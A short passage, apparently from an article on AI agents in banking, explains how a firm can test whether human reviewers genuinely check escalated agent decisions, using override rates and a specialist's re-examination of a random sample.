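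They also have to find out whether the people at those thresholds are checking. LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, lists a control under which firms track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking. To find out, a bank could have a specialist re-examine a random sample of escalated decisions. Say reviewers overrode 2% of them. If the specialist finds that 10% were wrong, the reviewers are missing most of the errors. If the specialist finds that only the same 2% were wrong, the reviewers are catching the errors, and the bank may be sending them too many cases.
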